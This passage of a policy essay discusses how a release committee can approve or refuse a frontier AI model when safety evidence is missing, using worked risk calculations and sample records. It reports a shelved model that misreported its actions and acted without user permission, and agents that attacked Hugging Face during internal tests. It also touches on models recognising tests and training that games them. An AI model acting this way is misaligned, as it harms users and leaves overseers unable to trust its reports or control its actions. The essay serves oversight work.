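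Confidentiality also makes it hard to protect people from retaliation, because the committee can't forbid management to dismiss someone without revealing who that person is. One solution is for management to notify the chair before it dismisses anyone in a safety role or removes their access to safety work. The chair privately checks the name against the list of people who have used the channel. If the name is there, the committee reviews the evidence before the decision takes effect. Urgent cases, such as suspected theft, would justify suspending access first. The committee should also review some cases where the person has never used the channel, so that a review doesn't identify someone as having used it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have told the SSC about the three dismissals before the researchers did.

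People will soon stop sending reports if they never get an answer. The EU directive requires a company to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Those deadlines may be adequate for a workplace investigation but are too slow for a launch. A release committee could acknowledge messages within two working days and answer them within ten, and always before it votes. In its answer, the committee should explain what it checked and found, as far as security allows.

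Some disagreements will remain, and the committee should attach them to the release file. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a comparable practice, in which staff can formally decline to concur with a document they worked on, and their objection goes with it to the official who signs. For the invented cyber test, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | The memo gives a 9 per cent success rate. The model solved 30 per cent of exercises at least once in ten tries, which is above the 20 per cent warning line. |
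| Management's answer | The threshold refers to the average attempt. |
| Reply | The threshold doesn't specify a measure, and a real attacker can retry. |
| What would settle it | A test with 50 attempts per exercise and the product's safeguards on |
| Committee's decision | Release only to known testers until that result arrives |

The person who raised the concern should approve the wording of its entry in the file, because a manager's summary could easily reduce the dispute to "some discussion of methodology". Asking what would settle the concern also discourages people from objecting to every release merely to protect themselves. An objection shouldn't block a release by itself, since that would give one mistaken employee a veto the committee never intended. But the committee should explain in the file why it went ahead, and keep the entry even if the release goes well, because the same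 weakness may matter more in the next model.

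## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Suppose an approver has asked for the register, the transcripts, the outside reviewers' findings and private meetings with technical staff, and has received most of them. Two tests on the register still have no result. The developer has given a reason for only one of the gaps and wants to launch next week.

### The choices

Outright approval makes sense if nothing in the missing items could change the decision. One way to check is to assume that the missing results are as bad as they could be. In the earlier worked example, a model that passed five independent tests had a 0.4 per cent chance of being unsafe. If the result of a sixth test is missing and the approver assumes the model failed it, the risk rises to 2.5 per cent. An approver that accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent can therefore approve without waiting for the result.

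Approval with conditions makes sense when a specific measure can make up for the missing evidence. For example, if nobody has tested the model with access to email, the committee can approve it without that access. Somebody has to check that the developer keeps to the conditions. A condition such as "complete the remaining tests after launch" gives the developer little reason to hurry.

Releasing a model to a small group can produce evidence that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use. But the group needs enough time to encounter rare failures. If a model seriously misbehaves in one task in 1,000,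 the group must run about 3,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access due "in the coming days". A few days may be enough to find a common fault but leave little time to investigate a rare one.

Deferring the decision is better when the missing evidence could change it and will arrive soon. The approver should name the item it is waiting for and set a date, because an open-ended deferral amounts to a refusal without reasons. An outright refusal is appropriate if the evidence shows too much risk, or if the developer could fill an important gap and won't. The developer also learns from a refusal what it would have to change.

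Finally, an approver can decline to give an opinion. A financial auditor who finds that a company's accounts are seriously wrong gives an adverse opinion, but one who couldn't get enough evidence to judge them can disclaim an opinion. This would suit an advisory body such as UK AISI, which could state that it had too little time or access to reach a view. It suits a board with a veto much less well, because the launch may go ahead if the board does nothing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept accounts whose auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so the company has to resolve the problem. A board's rules would similarly need to block a release when the board gives no opinion.

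### Who has to prove the case

Lawyers distinguish between the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. For a powerful model, the developer should probably carry both burdens, since it has the evidence and gains from the release. If the approver had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer would benefit from withholding bad results.

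The main objection is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe for every use, so an approver could block any release by asking for more proof. The approver can answer this by setting an acceptable level of risk for particular terms of release and explaining what evidence would be enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if a developer's tests didn't demonstrate acceptable safety.

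Around the start of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued for putting the burden on developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A developer that measured its own models' perplexity could therefore influence whether it had to demonstrate adequate safeguards.

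The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and a burden of proof has little effect if nobody can stop a developer that fails to meet it. In an earlier blueprint for federal law, OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend mitigations, but "not to approve or block deployments", according to a journalist's summary quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

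Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for some of its own research, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity when monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A release committee could use the same default with a longer deadline.

### When a gap counts as bad news

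Suppose the approver has seen one honestly reported pass, which leaves a 10 per cent risk that the model is unsafe. The developer has finished another independent test listed in the register, but the approver never receives the result. If the developer would always withhold a failure, the approver has to estimate how often it would also withhold a pass.

If the developer would withhold a pass one time in five, the approver would hear nothing about 68 per cent of unsafe models and 28 per cent of safe ones. The risk is then

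(0.1 × 0.68) ÷ (0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.28) = 21 per cent

| Chance that the developer would withhold a pass | Risk after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 10% |

A reason for withholding a result is convincing only if it would have applied equally to a good result. A company that never circulates any biological test results fits the last row, and an approver can't infer anything about the model from its silence. A company that published its last four biological results and calls the fifth too sensitive is much closer to the first row. Even in the last row the risk stays at 10 per cent, so an approver with a 5 per cent limit can't approve the release. The approver can refuse because the evidence is too weak, without accusing anyone of hiding a failure.

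An approver can fairly treat a gap as bad news if:

- the register, a log or a witness shows that the result exists;
- the approver asked for it by name and allowed reasonable time;
- the developer could have shared it safely, for example with a cleared expert;
- the developer gave no reason, or one that would not have applied to a good result;
- the developer knew beforehand that the approver would draw this conclusion.

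Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American federal judge can let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive its opponent of them. An approver doesn't need to prove intent, because it is estimating a risk, not punishing the developer.

### What a safety case adds

Unlike a list of missing results, a safety case can help show which ones matter. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear plant operators have long had to write safety cases.

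For the invented cyber test, the main claim might be that a public release won't give attackers serious help in breaking into networks. The developer could support this in three ways:

1. The model is not good enough at break-ins to help much.
2. If it is good enough, its safeguards block harmful requests.
3. If a request gets through, monitoring catches the user before serious harm occurs.

The model solved 30 per cent of the exercises at least once in ten tries, which badly weakens the claim that its ability is limited. The case for release then depends on the safeguards and monitoring, so a missing test of the safeguards matters more than any other item. A committee that overlooked this might think its file was almost complete because it had received 40 of the 41 test reports.

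On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress, and storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and exclude internal and public deployment.

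thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists other elements that would be useful in a release file. These include written dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a project isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also doubts that the complete list would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

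By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and from there to customers. But the developer still writes the safety case and can leave out evidence against it. A British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found this kind of failure after an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. An approver should therefore ask for a list of unresolved items at the front of the safety case.

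### Setting the standard before the tests

A committee that keeps asking for more tests may end up with less evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a developer that pays for tests and gains from approval whether or not its product is good. Everyone sees each result as it arrives. The developer stops testing when the results meet the approver's standard, or when they become so bad that more testing isn't worth the cost.

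If the approver can only accept or reject a single application, the developer stops testing as soon as the evidence makes approval barely worthwhile for the approver. If the approver can always ask for more, as the FDA could after 1938, it holds out for stronger evidence because it doesn't pay for the tests. The developer expects this and gives up sooner. Both do better if the approver commits to a standard in advance, which Henry and Ottaviani associate with the powers Congress gave the FDA in 1962. The approver then chooses a more lenient standard than it would otherwise insist on, so the developer keeps testing for longer after bad results.

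Some invented figures show the size of the effect. The risk starts at 20 per cent, and the approver would break even by approving at 10 per cent. Without a commitment, it holds out until the risk falls to 2 per cent, and the developer gives up if the risk reaches 25. With a commitment to approve at 5 per cent, the developer carries on until the risk reaches 40. If the evidence arrives in small steps, the chances of approval are

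(25 − 20) ÷ (25 − 2) = 22 per cent without the commitment

(40 − 20) ÷ (40 − 5) = 57 per cent with it

If 80 out of 100 models are safe, the approver would approve about 21 safe models and fewer than one unsafe model without the commitment. With it, the approver would approve about 54 safe models and three unsafe ones. If the approver breaks even at a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe, one unsafe release does as much harm as nine safe ones do good. Counting each safe release as one, the commitment raises the approver's net benefit from 17 to 29.

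The model's assumption that everyone sees the results is a serious limitation for AI releases. If a developer can withhold results, a promise to approve after two passes gives it a reason to keep running tests until it has two. Henry and Ottaviani (2014) also considered strategic withholding in an earlier draft with the same title. An approver can reduce the problem by applying its standard to every result on the register.

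If tests are free and delay costs nothing, the approver's commitment leads to full information and no mistaken decisions. When tests or delays are expensive, Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the applicant more control is often better overall. They count the developer's profit as well as the approver's gains and losses, so the case for applicant control is much weaker if a bad release could do severe harm. Automated AI tests are often cheap compared with clinical trials, but delays can be very expensive.

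### A decision at a 5 per cent limit

With a 5 per cent limit, the approver in the earlier example approves after five independent passes (0.4 per cent) but refuses after one pass picked from five results (18.7 per cent). The next table shows how further evidence or different terms would affect that refusal.

| What changes | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One further independent pass | 9.3% | Refuse, or defer for another test |
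| Two further independent passes | 4.4% | Approve |
| A pass on a test that flags 90% of unsafe models | 2.5% | Approve |
| An attestation of five passes, with a 10% chance of a false signature from a developer with a worse record | 3.9% | Approve |
| The same attestation, with a 20% chance | 6.7% | Refuse |
| A limited release that would prevent serious harm from three unsafe models in four | 4.7% | Approve the limited release only |

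Whoever runs the further tests must report the results whether or not they flag the model. As before, the tests flag 10 per cent of safe models. One harder test helps more here than two ordinary ones, so the approver should ask for a harder test before asking for more tests.

An attestation is useful only to the extent that the approver trusts it. In this example, an officer signs that the model passed all five tests but can't hand over the reports. The approver can accept this if fewer than about 14 per cent of developers with a worse record would sign falsely. The wording also matters. "We started five evaluations of this risk, and the model passed them all" is specific enough to be proved false, but "we have shared all relevant information" leaves the officer to decide what was relevant. Even a truthful attestation doesn't strengthen weak evidence. If the officer signs that the developer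 ran only one test and the model passed, the risk is still 10 per cent.

A limited release lets fewer people use the model and lets the developer watch them more closely, though the model itself is no safer. This helps most against misuse. It helps less if the model exceeds its instructions, because it can then harm people who never agreed to take part. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests and had no customers. The approver should therefore estimate how much a limited release reduces each risk, and restrict the model's tools as well as its users.

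### Would a fine deter a false attestation?

The chance of a false signature depends partly on what the developer could gain and lose. A simple calculation needs four assumptions:

- **Gain:** hiding a bad result brings the release forward by a month, which is worth $500 million.
- **Fine:** a developer that gets caught pays 3 per cent of its $40 billion turnover, or $1.2 billion.
- **Keeping the gain:** the developer keeps the $500 million even if it gets caught.
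- **Motive:** it cares only about its average financial result.

The fine deters the developer if the chance of detection, p, satisfies

p × $1.2 billion > $500 million

so p has to be above about 42 per cent. "Detection" here means that the regulator finds the false statement, proves it and imposes the full fine. If it usually imposes half the maximum, p has to be above 83 per cent.

California caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which is too little to deter the developer even if it is certain to be caught. Releasing early would earn the developer that much in less than an hour and a half. A regulator would need to prove more than 500 separate violations to take away the gain.

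The calculation leaves out the loss of approval, which could matter more than the fine. Suppose a developer that is caught must also withdraw the model for three months, at a cost of $1.5 billion. With the 3 per cent fine, the combined penalty deters the developer if the chance of detection is above about 19 per cent. With the $1 million fine, the chance must be above 33 per cent. A board can impose the withdrawal itself by making its approval conditional on the attestation being true.

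Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for safety files would make the officer who signs them personally liable, giving that officer a strong reason to refuse to sign a false statement, even if the company would gain from it. The rule might also lead officers to hedge every sentence, so the approver would have to insist on specific answers.

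The effect of reputation is less certain. Customers may leave a developer that lied about a test, but a developer may also hide a bad result to protect its reputation.

Detection often depends on employees reporting what they know. In the earlier example, with ten reluctant employees, the approver had a 40 per cent chance of hearing about an omission, just short of the 42 per cent needed here. A protected reporting channel could therefore deter omissions as well as a larger fine would, and a board can set up such a channel without a new law.

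### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of safety results. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried, researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model completed difficult tasks without help more often than its predecessors and wrote better, but it was also more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

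The report attributes the decision only to "the company". Like Jain's statement in CBS News, it doesn't name the tests or give any scores.

The SSC's role is also unclear, and neither report mentions it. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gave the committee oversight of management's decisions on safeguards. But in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the procedure may have changed by late September. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The public record therefore doesn't establish whether the committee saw the results, asked for the refusal or heard about it afterwards.

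The refusal came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been useful to the company. But a model that misreports its work and acts without permission is also a poor product, and thezvi notes that Altman put the decision in the "normal course" category because the model would not have been good for users. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that is both unsafe and unpleasant to use, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

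*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. An outside approver would have needed the same test results to reach the same conclusion, and might not have received them.

OpenAI hopes to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. A reviewer of one of these models should ask for the tests that Astra failed and the new model's results on them. Further training could improve scores on those tests more than it improves behaviour in general, so the reviewer should also ask for new tests that the training team hasn't seen.

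### A model sign-off record

An approver should write down what it knew before the launch, when nobody can adjust the account to fit the outcome. This record continues the invented cyber example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Limited release to 40 named security firms. Public release deferred. Binding on management. |
| Product covered | The checkpoint saved on 3 August, with the safeguards and tools listed in the file |
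| Standard | At most a 5 per cent chance that the model is unsafe on the approved terms, agreed on 1 July before testing began |
| Evidence seen | The register, the full cyber report and all 400 transcripts. The committee's adviser regraded 60 of them and found no material errors. |
| Evidence requested and not received | **Cyber test with safeguards on:** not yet run; due on 15 September. **Biological test report:** withheld as hazardous; a cleared expert read it and confirmed a pass. **Log of the abandoned cyber run:** no reason given; the committee counted the run as a failure. |
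| Estimated risk | About 19 per cent for a public release and just under 5 per cent for the limited one. The adviser is least sure how often the cyber test would catch an unsafe model. |
| Dissent | One director would have refused, because attackers could steal a tester's account. The evaluation lead objects to management's use of the 9 per cent figure; her own statement is attached. |
| Conditions | No access to email or stored passwords. Daily review of flagged sessions. Management reports every breach to the chair within two working days. |
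| Expiry | 30 November, or earlier if one of the agreed reopening triggers occurs. The release ends unless the committee renews its approval. |
| Signatures | Each director's name, vote and time of signing, with the names of those absent |

The "not received" field should record management's reason for each gap and the committee's response. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether the directors considered the missing log or overlooked it. The entry for the biological test shows that a committee can respect a good reason for secrecy and still get an answer.

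Most of this record can remain confidential, but the committee should publish a short version for customers and other approvers. It could read, "The committee allowed a limited release until 30 November. It did not receive two of the nine results it requested, and one director voted against the release."
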